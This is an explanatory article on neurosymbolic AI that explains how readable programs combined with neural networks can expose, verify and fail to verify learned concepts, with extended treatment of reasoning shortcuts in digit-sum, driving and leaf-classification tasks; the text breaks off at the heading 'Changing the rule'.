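# Neurosymbolic programs as a means of inspecting and verifying what AI systems have learned

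## Neural networks, symbolic programs and the three checks

A neurosymbolic program combines a neural network, which recognises patterns in data, with symbolic code, whose steps a person can read and a computer can check. Researchers build such programs partly in the hope of seeing inside AI systems. If a system's decisions pass through readable code with named parts, people might be able to find out which concepts the system has learned, tell sound reasoning from plausible invention, and repair training that has produced the wrong concepts. Whether they can do so depends on how the code relates to the network, which varies a good deal between systems.

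### What a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network for recognising handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel, combines these values in successive layers, and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Training compares the output with the right answer on thousands of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure known as gradient descent. Nobody programs in what a loop or a stroke looks like. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

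A network that works on new inputs has usually formed abstractions, meaning general concepts or rules that it applies across many inputs, but these cannot be read directly from its weights. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as do larger components, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. The network may also use a method that no person would think to look for. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, a small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. People might do this sum by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

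Large language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. Each head computes a table of weights, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), that sets how much each token draws on each other token. Q and K are two sets of numbers derived from the tokens, d is the length of each token's list in K, and softmax turns each row of QKᵀ/√d into positive weights that add up to one. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) counts 672 such heads in Llama-3B, a fairly small model. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a page that collects the AI company Anthropic's research on the subject, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work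 internally".

### What a symbolic program offers

A symbolic program consists of explicit rules or code that compute an output from named concepts. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of methods for learning such programs from data, describes one that decides whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. It labels a moment as a sniff if the distance between the mice is small or their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network on the same task. A biologist can object to this rule, for instance because it ignores which way the mice are facing, whereas the network has no comparable rule to object to.

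The mouse program is written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. The blocks include a function that selects and weights the distance measurements, another that does the same for accelerations, an if-then-else construct, and an instruction to repeat a calculation for each moment of a recording. Learning means searching the programs these blocks can form for one that fits the data. The number of candidates grows very quickly with program length, so Chaudhuri describes several ways to narrow the search. A top-down search starts from an empty template and fills its gaps one at a time, dropping any partial program that provably cannot meet the requirements. A bottom-up search combines small complete programs into larger ones. Another method is to write the whole problem as a logical constraint and give it to a solver, software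 that decides whether a formula follows from others or contradicts them. More recent systems use a neural network, often a language model, to propose the most likely programs first. Gradient descent can then fit the remaining numbers, such as a distance threshold.

The search can find only programs that the chosen language can express. If the language includes only distances and accelerations, no program written in it can use gaze, even if gaze is what matters.

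### Joining the two parts

The mouse program receives distances as input. When the raw input is an image, the neural part has to supply the concepts. We can write the neural part as a concept extractor f, which maps an input x to concepts c, and the symbolic part as a program β, which maps c to an answer y (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*). The whole system computes y = β(f(x)).

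The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a programming language for such combinations. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the answer is the sum of the digits. The extractor f processes each image separately and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The program β is a single rule: if the first image shows N and the second shows M, the answer is N + M.

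Because f outputs probabilities, β has to add up the cases. Suppose f gives the left image a 0.9 chance of being a 3 and a 0.1 chance of being an 8, and the right image a 0.8 chance of being a 5 and a 0.2 chance of being a 6. The probability that the sum is 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probabilities of 9, 13 and 14 are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. In general, the probability of an answer y is the total probability of the concept combinations c for which β(c) = y.

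This arithmetic is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any digit probability would change the probability of the right sum. Training can therefore send the error back through β into the weights of f. Manhaeve and colleagues trained their digit reader this way on sums alone, without labels for individual digits. This avoids a great deal of labelling, but it also means that nothing in the training data directly ties the symbol "3" to pictures of threes.

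### Where the program comes from

In the digit adder, people write the program and build it around the network, so that every answer has to pass through named concepts. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. Distillation is another way to get a program written in named concepts. Developers first train an ordinary network, N, and then search a domain-specific language for the program e that minimises Dist(e, N), the difference between the program's behaviour and the network's. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learned to drive a simulated racing car with a neural network, which it then distilled into short control code. A program produced this way is a surrogate program, meaning that it imitates a network that was trained without it.

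Other researchers extract the program from the components of a finished network. Hayes and colleagues do this for attention heads, using a language model to write Python functions that reproduce a head's table of weights from the text alone. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, calls extraction a daunting task for large language models, "if not impossible", because of their size, and recommends extracting knowledge from small parts of a network during training. Working on one head at a time is another way to address the problem of size, though explaining a collection of heads still falls short of explaining the whole model.

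A language model can also write the program, as code, as a rule in plain words, or as an argument that software then translates into formal logic (a step called autoformalization). Such programs are easy to obtain and read, but they are just more model output, and the way the model produces them doesn't guarantee that its answer depended on them.

### Grounding, faithfulness and validity

How much a readable program reveals depends on its grounding, faithfulness and validity. Grounding is the link between a symbol in the program and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. Faithfulness is how closely the program matches the computation the model performs. Validity means that a conclusion follows logically from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The digit adder shows how easily a program can have one of these properties but lack another.

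Grounding can fail even when every training answer is right. Marconato and colleagues imagine a training set with only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The extractor might learn the right digits, but it might equally learn to read the picture of a 4 as 3, a 5 as 6, a 3 as 1 and a 2 as 4. Since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, the training error is zero either way. With the second reading, the program still adds correctly, but the digits it adds are wrong. The error appears only on a new pair, such as pictures of a 5 and a 2, for which the system answers 10 instead of 7. Marconato and colleagues call wrong meanings that still give right answers a reasoning shortcut. A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights is a more serious instance.

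The example works only because its training set is tiny. The usual version of the task contains every combination of digits, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes that version as provably free of such shortcuts. If one network reads both images, it must read a 4 as 4 to get the sum of two 4s right, because only 4 gives 8 when added to itself. Whether answers alone can fix the meaning of the concepts therefore depends on the rule and the data, and more training on the same two examples would not help.

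A program can also be unfaithful to the network it is meant to explain. Suppose developers train a plain network to map two digit images directly to one of the 19 possible sums, then propose a surrogate program that reads the left digit, reads the right digit and adds them. The program may agree with the network on every pair, use its symbols correctly and reason validly, while the network does something else, such as looking up each of the hundred pairs in a memorised table. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of attempts to explain networks' inner workings, says that a key challenge is to distinguish explanations that reflect a model's computation from stories that people impose on it. Comparing outputs cannot show whether the program is faithful, so researchers use interchange interventions. They might run the network on a 3 and a 5, but replace the internal value that supposedly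 stores the left digit with the value from a run in which the left digit was a 4. If the program is faithful, the network's answer should change from 8 to 9. If it stays at 8, that value does not play the role the program assigns it.

This worry largely disappears for β when the program is built into the system, as in the original adder, because β itself computes the answer. The worry remains for f, because the rule N + M does not show how the network gets from pixels to digits.

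A program can also be well grounded and faithful and still draw invalid conclusions. For example, a network might be trained on labels that mistakenly kept only the last digit of each sum. An accurate surrogate would read both digits correctly, add them and drop the tens. Given a 7 and a 5, it would conclude that the sum is 2, which does not follow. The program would still be an excellent account of the network, and it could help someone find the fault in the training data.

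### Testing for hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact or inference but that its input, sources or premises do not support. Testing for one requires defining what counts as support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the real world but contradicts the passage, so whether it is an error depends on which of the two it is checked against.

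Their definition therefore requires a tester to specify a reference world, the part of it available to the model, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. The reference world may be a document, a database or a program. The tester breaks the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, if an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, a summary stating that revenue exceeded them contains a hallucination.

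This criterion is narrower than the everyday one because Liu and colleagues do not automatically count claims marked unknown as hallucinations. Earlier research on summarisation did count them, as "extrinsic" hallucinations, and reserved "intrinsic" for contradictions of the source. An unsupported claim can mislead a reader as much as a false one, so it seems best to count both and report them separately.

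Valid reasoning has a stricter test: an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation where all its premises are true. For arguments in a suitable formal logic, a solver can search for a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the stated premises serve as the reference world, the solver's possible findings correspond to the three labels. For example, if the premises are that the two digits add up to 9 and that the left digit is 4, it follows that the right digit is 5, and the claim that it is 6 is a contradiction. If the only premise is the sum, the claim that the left digit is 4 is unsupported, even if the picture shows a 4.

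A solver working from the premises cannot determine whether they are true. If a model infers that "a Japanese writer won that year" from "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" and "Murakami is Japanese", the inference is valid, but the first premise is false because Jon Fosse won the prize. Catching this kind of hallucination requires comparing the premises with the world, which is again a question of grounding in a system that works from images.

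### The claim that programs are easier to interpret and verify

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that neurosymbolic representations are "commonly, easier to interpret and formally verify than neural networks". They reason that these programs are easier to interpret because they consist of modules and symbolic building blocks, and so resemble human-written code more closely, especially when the learning method favours simple structures. A reader who knows what the blocks mean can work out what the whole program does.

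Verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. This is difficult for deep networks because analysing even their simple properties is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Existing tools work best on programs that are small or divide into parts, and networks are neither. Symbolic programs often have one or both of these qualities, so methods developed over decades for checking ordinary software apply to them. If a program still contains a neural part, a verifier can replace that part with an arbitrary choice and check that the property holds for every possible choice. In the digit adder, this means letting f return any two digits. The answer then always lies between 0 and 18, and the proof requires no knowledge of the network. The same method cannot prove that the answer equals the sum of the digits in the pictures, because that depends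 on f reading them correctly.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' own discussion of driving systems shows a weakness in the argument for interpretability. The developers of these systems assume that the domain-specific language is restricted enough to make its programs interpretable. That assumption is reasonable for a few lines of control code, but it is weaker than evidence that people who read the code understand the system better.

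Later overviews repeat the claim with different conditions. Chaudhuri lists interpretability and verifiability among the key advantages over deep learning, and notes that only fairly small neural networks have been verified so far. For Marconato and colleagues, interpretability depends on correct grounding. d'Avila Garcez asks that every extracted description come with a measure of its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, present the approach as a principled response to hallucination because it can place verifiable constraints on a model's output. They also observe that a system can be verifiable without being fully interpretable: AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, produces proofs that a computer can check, but it cannot explain why it proposes a particular intermediate step.

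Chiatti and colleagues concede that their treatment is qualitative and that the field still needs formal definitions and concrete metrics. Until then, the 2021 claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test one system at a time. A readable program is evidence for the claim if it leads people to something true about the network, or to a proof that still holds once the symbols have to refer to real things, and evidence against it if it leaves people confident but mistaken.

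## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

BDD-OIA is a dataset of real dashcam frames labelled with the actions open to the driver. Marconato and colleagues use a simplified version to show how grounding can fail even when the symbolic program is correct. For each frame, the concept extractor predicts whether each of three concepts is present: green light, red light and pedestrian. Under the program's traffic rule, the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and may go only if there is a green light and neither of the other two. The training frames are labelled only "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept in every frame is expensive.

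Suppose the extractor learns to report "red light" whenever a frame contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports "pedestrian". It still recognises green lights correctly. The table compares its reports with the correct ones.

| In the frame | Correct report | Report with the shortcut | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go if there is a green light |
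| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | Both | Red light | Stop |

The reports differ in the last two rows, but both extractors lead to the same action in every row. Both therefore have a training error of zero, and nothing in the labels favours the correct one. Even a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not help, because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights in exactly the same way. In the example of the two digit sums, by contrast, the problem was that the training set was too small.

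The mistake shows up in the system's explanations. When the car stops for a pedestrian on a street without traffic lights, the program gives a red light as the reason.

### Why correct labels leave the concepts open

To define a reasoning shortcut formally, let g(x) be the concepts really present in frame x. As before, f is the extractor and β the rule. The extractor has learned a shortcut if

β(f(x)) = β(g(x)) for every x that occurs in training, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some of them.

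The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* by Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023). They also proved that a system such as DeepProbLog reaches the best possible training score exactly when its reported concepts, combined with the rule, give the right label on every example. The true concepts meet this condition, but others may too.

A shortcut is easy to construct whenever two different concept combinations, c and c′, lead to the same label. Let f output c′ on every frame whose true combination is c, and match g on all other frames. Where f and g differ, β(f(x)) = β(c′) = β(c) = β(g(x)), so the label is still right. The extractor f therefore makes no label errors but is wrong about the concepts every time c occurs.

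The construction requires a rule that sends at least two combinations to the same label and a network flexible enough to represent f. The first requirement is always met when there are more combinations than labels, and here there are eight combinations and two labels. For the second, most of the theory makes the idealised assumption that the network can represent any function, but a large image network needs little flexibility to respond to pedestrians and red lights in the same way.

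### Counting the wrong readings

Three yes/no concepts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Only one (green light, no red light, no pedestrian) means go, and the other seven mean stop. Suppose all eight occur in training and the extractor is unrestricted. We can describe what it has learned as a mapping from each true combination to the one it reports. To keep every label right, the mapping must send the "go" combination to itself, but it can send each of the others to any of the seven "stop" combinations. That allows 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings. One is the intended reading, and the other 823,542 are shortcuts.

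This agrees with the general formula in the survey by Marconato and colleagues, which counts the mappings that preserve the label of every combination seen in training and subtracts one for the intended mapping. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit count of these label-preserving mappings for the case in which every combination occurs and the extractor is unrestricted. Each label contributes a factor of nⁿ, where n is the number of combinations that lead to it. The driving task therefore has 1¹ × 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. Of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible mappings, about one in twenty would give the correct label for every combination.

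The number of label-preserving mappings depends on the rule. If the car could go whenever there was no red light or pedestrian, regardless of the green light, two combinations would mean go and six would mean stop, and the number would fall to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. Leaving combinations out of the training data raises the number, because the extractor can then output anything for them. For the full BDD-OIA task, with 21 concepts and four actions, the same formula gives a number with just over 900 digits.

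These figures show how little the labels constrain the mapping, but they do not give the probability of a shortcut, because training does not pick a mapping at random. Many of the mappings would be bizarre. One reports a pedestrian as a red light and a red light as a pedestrian, but reports no light of any colour when both appear with a green light. That last report still means stop, because it contains no green light, but the mapping does not seem easier to learn than the correct one.

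The count also covers only extractors that assign all their probability to one reading. An extractor can instead split it, for instance by giving a pedestrian a 70% probability of being a red light and a 30% probability of being a pedestrian. If both readings lead to "stop", any such split does too, so there are infinitely many further shortcuts. For systems that reason with probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, the survey by Marconato and colleagues reports that if there are no single-reading shortcuts, there are no mixed ones either. An extractor that always produces the right label must then have learned the right concepts.

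### When the rule does fix the concepts

Two small tasks show what it takes to eliminate every shortcut. Both use a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and one network that reads each image separately. In the first task, the label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the labels right, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match. In the second task, the label is the sum. Only 0 + 0 gives 0 and only 1 + 1 gives 2, so pairs of equal digits fix the reading, as the two 4s did in the full digit-sum task, and no shortcut is left.

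Using the same network for each image matters as much as the rule. If a single network took in both images together and reported both bits, it could report (1, 0) for (0, 1) and still get the sum right. XOR would then allow 2² × 2² = 16 label-preserving mappings, 15 of them shortcuts, whereas a shared network has only one shortcut. With three bits, XOR has no shortcuts for a shared network, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three positions changes the answer.

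Two general results underlie these examples. The first, a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues cited in the survey, applies to unrestricted extractors. If the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label error and unbounded concept error. In the driving task, "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the frames are labelled "go", the average is four. This is below the maximum of seven, which it would reach only if every label identified a single combination.

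The error is "unbounded" because the theorem measures it as minus the logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination. As the extractor becomes certain of a wrong answer, that probability approaches zero and the error grows without limit. The share of frames it misreads, however, cannot exceed 100%. In the driving task, a shortcut can misread every "stop" frame but no "go" frame, since only one combination means go.

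Wang and colleagues proved a more encouraging result in 2023, also described in the survey, for shared extractors, where one network reads each of k images. Suppose that when all k images show the same concept, the rule gives a different label for each concept, as addition does for 4 + 4 and 5 + 5. Then, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error. If the rule lacks this property, as with the XOR of two bits, the label error can be zero while every concept is wrong.

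The root is easy to explain when k is two and the images are drawn independently. Suppose the network misreads a 4 as a 5 in a fraction q of all images. In a fraction q² of pairs, both images are 4s that it reads as 5s, and it outputs 10 instead of 8. The label error is at least q², so q is at most the square root of the label error. If 0.01% of sums are wrong, this mistake affects at most 1% of images. The argument fails if the training data never pair a digit with itself.

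This result does not apply to the driving task, because one frame contains both lights and pedestrians and the network processes the whole frame. If the "red light" output could depend only on red lights, and the other two outputs only on their own objects, all 823,542 shortcuts would disappear. But separating the objects requires much of the knowledge that training was supposed to supply.

### What the 2023 experiments found

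The theory shows that shortcuts are possible, so in 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained models to see whether shortcuts occur in practice, comparing DeepProbLog with two other designs. Semantic Loss penalises a network during training if its concepts and labels break the rule, but does not apply the rule afterwards. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can work on the rule directly.

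The first experiment used complete training data for two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits. The researchers kept only models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 30 for each design, and checked their concepts. When a single network reported all the concepts together, every XOR model had learned a shortcut. For digit sums, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. When the network had to process each bit or digit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut, as the theory predicts.

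A second experiment kept the separate processing but included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in training, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The even digits appeared in just four sums: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. These sums don't determine how the network must read each digit. If it reads 6 as 3, for example, it can read 0 as 3, 4 as 7, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get all four sums right.

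The table shows these results and those for the full driving task. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Design | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
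| Driving, 21 concepts | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

In the digit experiments, two of the designs gave nearly perfect sums while getting almost every digit wrong. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network mapped all ten digits to only three.

Some of the concept errors in the driving result must be ordinary mistakes, since a label score of 71.4 is far from perfect. Some of the dataset's concept annotations are also poor, particularly those for turning left. But an extractor trained directly on concept labels scored 60.3 on the concepts, which shows that the frames contained more information than DeepProbLog's 39.4 suggests, although that extractor's label score was lower, at 64.8. For some actions, DeepProbLog also reported the same combination of concepts regardless of what was in the frame, which is what a shortcut would produce.

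These were small networks on benchmarks, several of which the researchers had designed to expose the problem. Marconato and colleagues list many other cases in their survey but concede that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

The counting formula is convenient when every combination occurs and the extractor is unrestricted, but a developer usually wants to know whether a particular set of rules and examples determines the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The unknown values are the meanings of the network's outputs. There are no shortcuts if the intended assignment of meanings is the only one that satisfies all the conditions.

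In their opening example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training examples require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. If each output must have a different digit, one pair of outputs gets 0 and 3 and the other gets 1 and 2, in either order. Eight assignments meet these requirements, and seven of them are shortcuts.

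Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out swaps between pairs of concepts, like the one in the driving example, is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each output is one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all obey the rule, but the last two are shortcuts. A check of pairs would miss them because swapping any two digits in any of the three assignments breaks the rule.

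A complete check has to consider all assignments. Takemura and colleagues give the conditions to a solver, exclude the intended assignment and have the solver search for another. If it finds none, the rules are free of shortcuts. They prove that deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is even harder. The check is practical for small rule sets but may not be for large ones.

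Its result also depends on a default requirement that every output have a different meaning, so the analysis ignores extractors that merge two concepts. In one of the paper's examples, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the available digits are 0 to 4. If all five digits need different readings, only the correct assignment works. Without that requirement, a network can also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The models in the 2023 experiments that used three digits for ten had merged concepts in this way, as does a driving model that reports every pedestrian as a red light. The solver can also search without the requirement, which seems safer for neural networks.

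### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura and colleagues also describe shortcuts in terms of symmetries, which are relabellings of concept values that turn every valid solution into another valid solution, such as exchanging 0 and 1 in the XOR task. One can treat solutions that differ only by a symmetry as versions of the same failure. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a problem with their definition, which applies the same relabelling to every concept. That works for digits, but many benchmarks mix concepts of different types.

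In one such benchmark, CLE4EVR, the rule is that two objects must match in colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, the rule has 12 solutions, which form 66 pairs. To apply the definition, Xu numbered the values of each attribute and required a single relabelling of the numbers to work for all three attributes. Symmetry then failed to connect 60 of the 66 pairs, or 90.91%. When each attribute had its own relabelling, symmetry connected every pair, so the unconnected share was 0%.

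The 90.91% came from how the shapes were numbered. The rule treats all shapes alike, but listing them in a different order in a configuration file changed which ones counted as interchangeable. Xu does not dispute the shortcut counts that Takemura and colleagues published, but objects to applying their definition to mixed concepts without saying how to translate those concepts. The benchmark still has shortcuts at 0%, since all 12 combinations give the same label. The 0% means only that relabelling can turn any of these combinations into any other.

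For yes/no concepts, Xu proves that symmetry explains all the alternatives exactly when the valid combinations are the solutions of a set of XOR equations. The number of solutions to such equations is always a power of two, so the seven "stop" combinations in the driving task do not qualify. They have no symmetry of this kind, because any exchange of yes and no would turn one of them into the "go" combination. Xu's relabellings change the values of a single concept and cannot exchange one concept for another, so the analysis does not cover confusing pedestrians with red lights.

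Xu's experiments with trained models address a different gap, between the shortcuts that a rule permits and those that training produces. In 40,000 evaluations across ten training runs on digit arithmetic, models misread the digits but still gave the right answer 94 times. All 94 cases involved products equal to zero, as one would expect, because when one digit is 0 the other can be anything. None occurred at the 48 answers for which symmetry explains every alternative. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, all the shortcuts moved to cases involving 7.

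Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If the models had made their usual digit errors independently, about 6.2 errors per run would have left the answer unchanged, all in the same place. The observed figure was 9.4, so training added something beyond chance errors. These were isolated misreadings, whereas the 2023 models had systematically wrong concepts, and their rates should not be compared. But the results suggest that a very large count such as 823,542 is a poor guide to how often a model will go wrong.

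### The ambulance

A shortcut that is harmless in one task can become dangerous when developers reuse the concepts in another. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues imagine transferring the driving model's extractor to an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The survey by Marconato and colleagues adds an explicit safeguard, allowing the ambulance to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road.

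Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency. The extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian. Because "pedestrian" is false, the safeguard does not stop the ambulance, and the program allows it to go. The new rule is sensible and the program applies it correctly. The error comes from the extractor, which is unchanged and makes the same mistake it made in every training frame with a pedestrian. That mistake went unnoticed only because the old rule never required the system to tell pedestrians and red lights apart.

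The same thing can happen with smaller changes. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns to classify whether two objects have the same colour, first from grey and red objects and then from green and blue ones. It can solve both tasks with only two colour concepts, for instance by treating grey and green as one colour and red and blue as the other. If a later task pairs a grey object with a green one, the model will classify them as the same colour.

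### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues conclude in their survey that shortcuts are not an issue if accurate and compliant answers are all that anyone needs. A shortcut, by definition, leaves the labels correct, and it does not stop a system from complying with its rule. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any action that contradicts the reported concepts, whether or not those concepts are right.

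The reply is sound for a system that keeps the same rule, receives the same kinds of input as in training, and has users who care only about its answers. A machine that adds handwritten numbers on a standard form might qualify, if its training data covered the digit pairs it will receive. The original driving model might also qualify if its only job were to choose between stopping and going.

However, compliance provides less assurance than it seems to, because the rule applies to the concepts the extractor reports. The program satisfies "Stop if there is a pedestrian" even if the extractor never reports one. The car then stops for pedestrians only because the extractor reports something else that also means stop, and the rule cannot guarantee that this will continue in unfamiliar conditions. Semantic Loss provides even less assurance because it does not enforce the rule after training.

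The reply also fails when someone relies on the concepts themselves. An engineer who reads the driving model's explanations will believe that it can recognise pedestrians, and a formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would hold even though the model never marks "pedestrian" as true.

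## How wrongly learned concepts are detected and corrected

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaf classifier that usually named the right species but sometimes assigned leaves features that people could not see in the photograph. It uses three neural networks: one classifies the leaf's edge (six options, such as smooth or finely toothed), one its shape (five options) and one its texture (four options). A decision tree from a plant database then works out the species from these features. The researchers trained the networks with Scallop, which, like DeepProbLog, sends the error in the final answer back through the program. The training images had species labels but no labels for edge, shape or texture.

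The trained classifier was right for 81.1% of leaves. Stein and colleagues then kept the decision tree but replaced the three networks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model not trained on this task, and accuracy fell to 40.5%. To check whether training had made the networks much better at examining leaves, the researchers asked people to judge.

The survey had 15 questions on each of three features. Every question was about a leaf that Scallop classified correctly and Gemini did not, and on which the two systems disagreed about the feature in question. Ten people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, answered all 45 questions. For each question, participants saw a description and a small picture of the feature and judged whether Scallop's answer was correct, without knowing that "yes" meant siding with Scallop and "no" with Gemini. The table includes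 Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Feature | Scallop wrong, according to participants | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8% | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

These figures come from a small sample of disputed cases, so they do not show how often Scallop misreads leaves in general. The participants were not botanists and spent about eight seconds on each question. Still, Scallop identified the right species every time in this sample, and people rejected its description of the leaf's edge and shape more often than not. For texture, they agreed so little that the photographs probably do not show it clearly enough to judge.

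Two other benchmarks include the correct concepts, so human judges aren't needed. Among the questions that only Scallop answered correctly, its concepts were right 14% of the time for pictures of simple objects and never for stories about family relationships.

Stein and colleagues use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where the network reports something that does not appear in the input but that leads the program to the right answer. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts, where the correct concepts would also have given the right answer, and cases where they would not because the program is flawed. In one family story, the correct facts were not enough for the program to deduce the relationship, but it reached the right answer because Scallop's network wrongly reported that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Better training cannot repair a fault like this. If the decision tree depends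 on a texture that the photographs do not show, the developers have to change the tree or the photographs.

### Detecting wrong concepts

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before training. rsbench, a benchmark suite from 2024, collects tasks that are prone to shortcuts, including the digit and driving tasks. Its countrss tool estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. Listing them all is rarely possible. In the small driving task, adding a fourth yes/no concept would raise the number of mappings from about 17 million to 16¹⁶, or about 18 billion billion. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, countrss instead expresses the requirement that every label stay right as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The solver of Takemura and colleagues checks whether any shortcut exists at all.

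To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the network handles each concept separately. It can therefore count a driving model that swaps pedestrians and red lights, but it can miss one that reports a red light when it sees either one.

The easiest way to check the trained network is to test it on a sample of inputs that people have labelled with the correct concepts. The sample can be small because shortcuts cause systematic errors. If a driving model misses half of all pedestrians, the chance that it recognises all 20 pedestrians in a labelled sample is about one in a million. If it misses one in twenty, the chance is 36%, so rarer errors need a larger sample.

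A confusion matrix shows what kind of mistake the network makes. For digits, it has a row for each real digit and a column for each reported digit, so a network that makes no mistakes has entries only on the diagonal. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 but makes no other mistakes, two entries move off the diagonal, and the developer can fix the problem by swapping the two names. If it reads both 3 and 5 as 4, renaming cannot separate the 3s from the 5s.

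This merging leaves some columns empty. rsbench measures it as concept collapse, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concepts and p is the number the network ever outputs. The 2023 models that used only three digits to represent all ten had a collapse of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A network that only swaps 0 and 1 has a collapse of zero, so this measure cannot replace checking accuracy.

Developers who lack concept labels can train several networks until each gives the right answers, then compare the concepts they predict. Suppose one network classifies every pedestrian as a red light and another identifies pedestrians correctly, while both identify green lights with certainty. When a pedestrian is present, averaging their outputs gives "pedestrian" a probability of one half. The entropy of the averaged output, which measures uncertainty, is therefore high only for the concepts in doubt. Disagreement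 among networks that all answer correctly is good evidence of a shortcut, but agreement is weaker evidence of correct concepts because networks trained in the same way may all learn the same easy shortcut.

### Changing the rule

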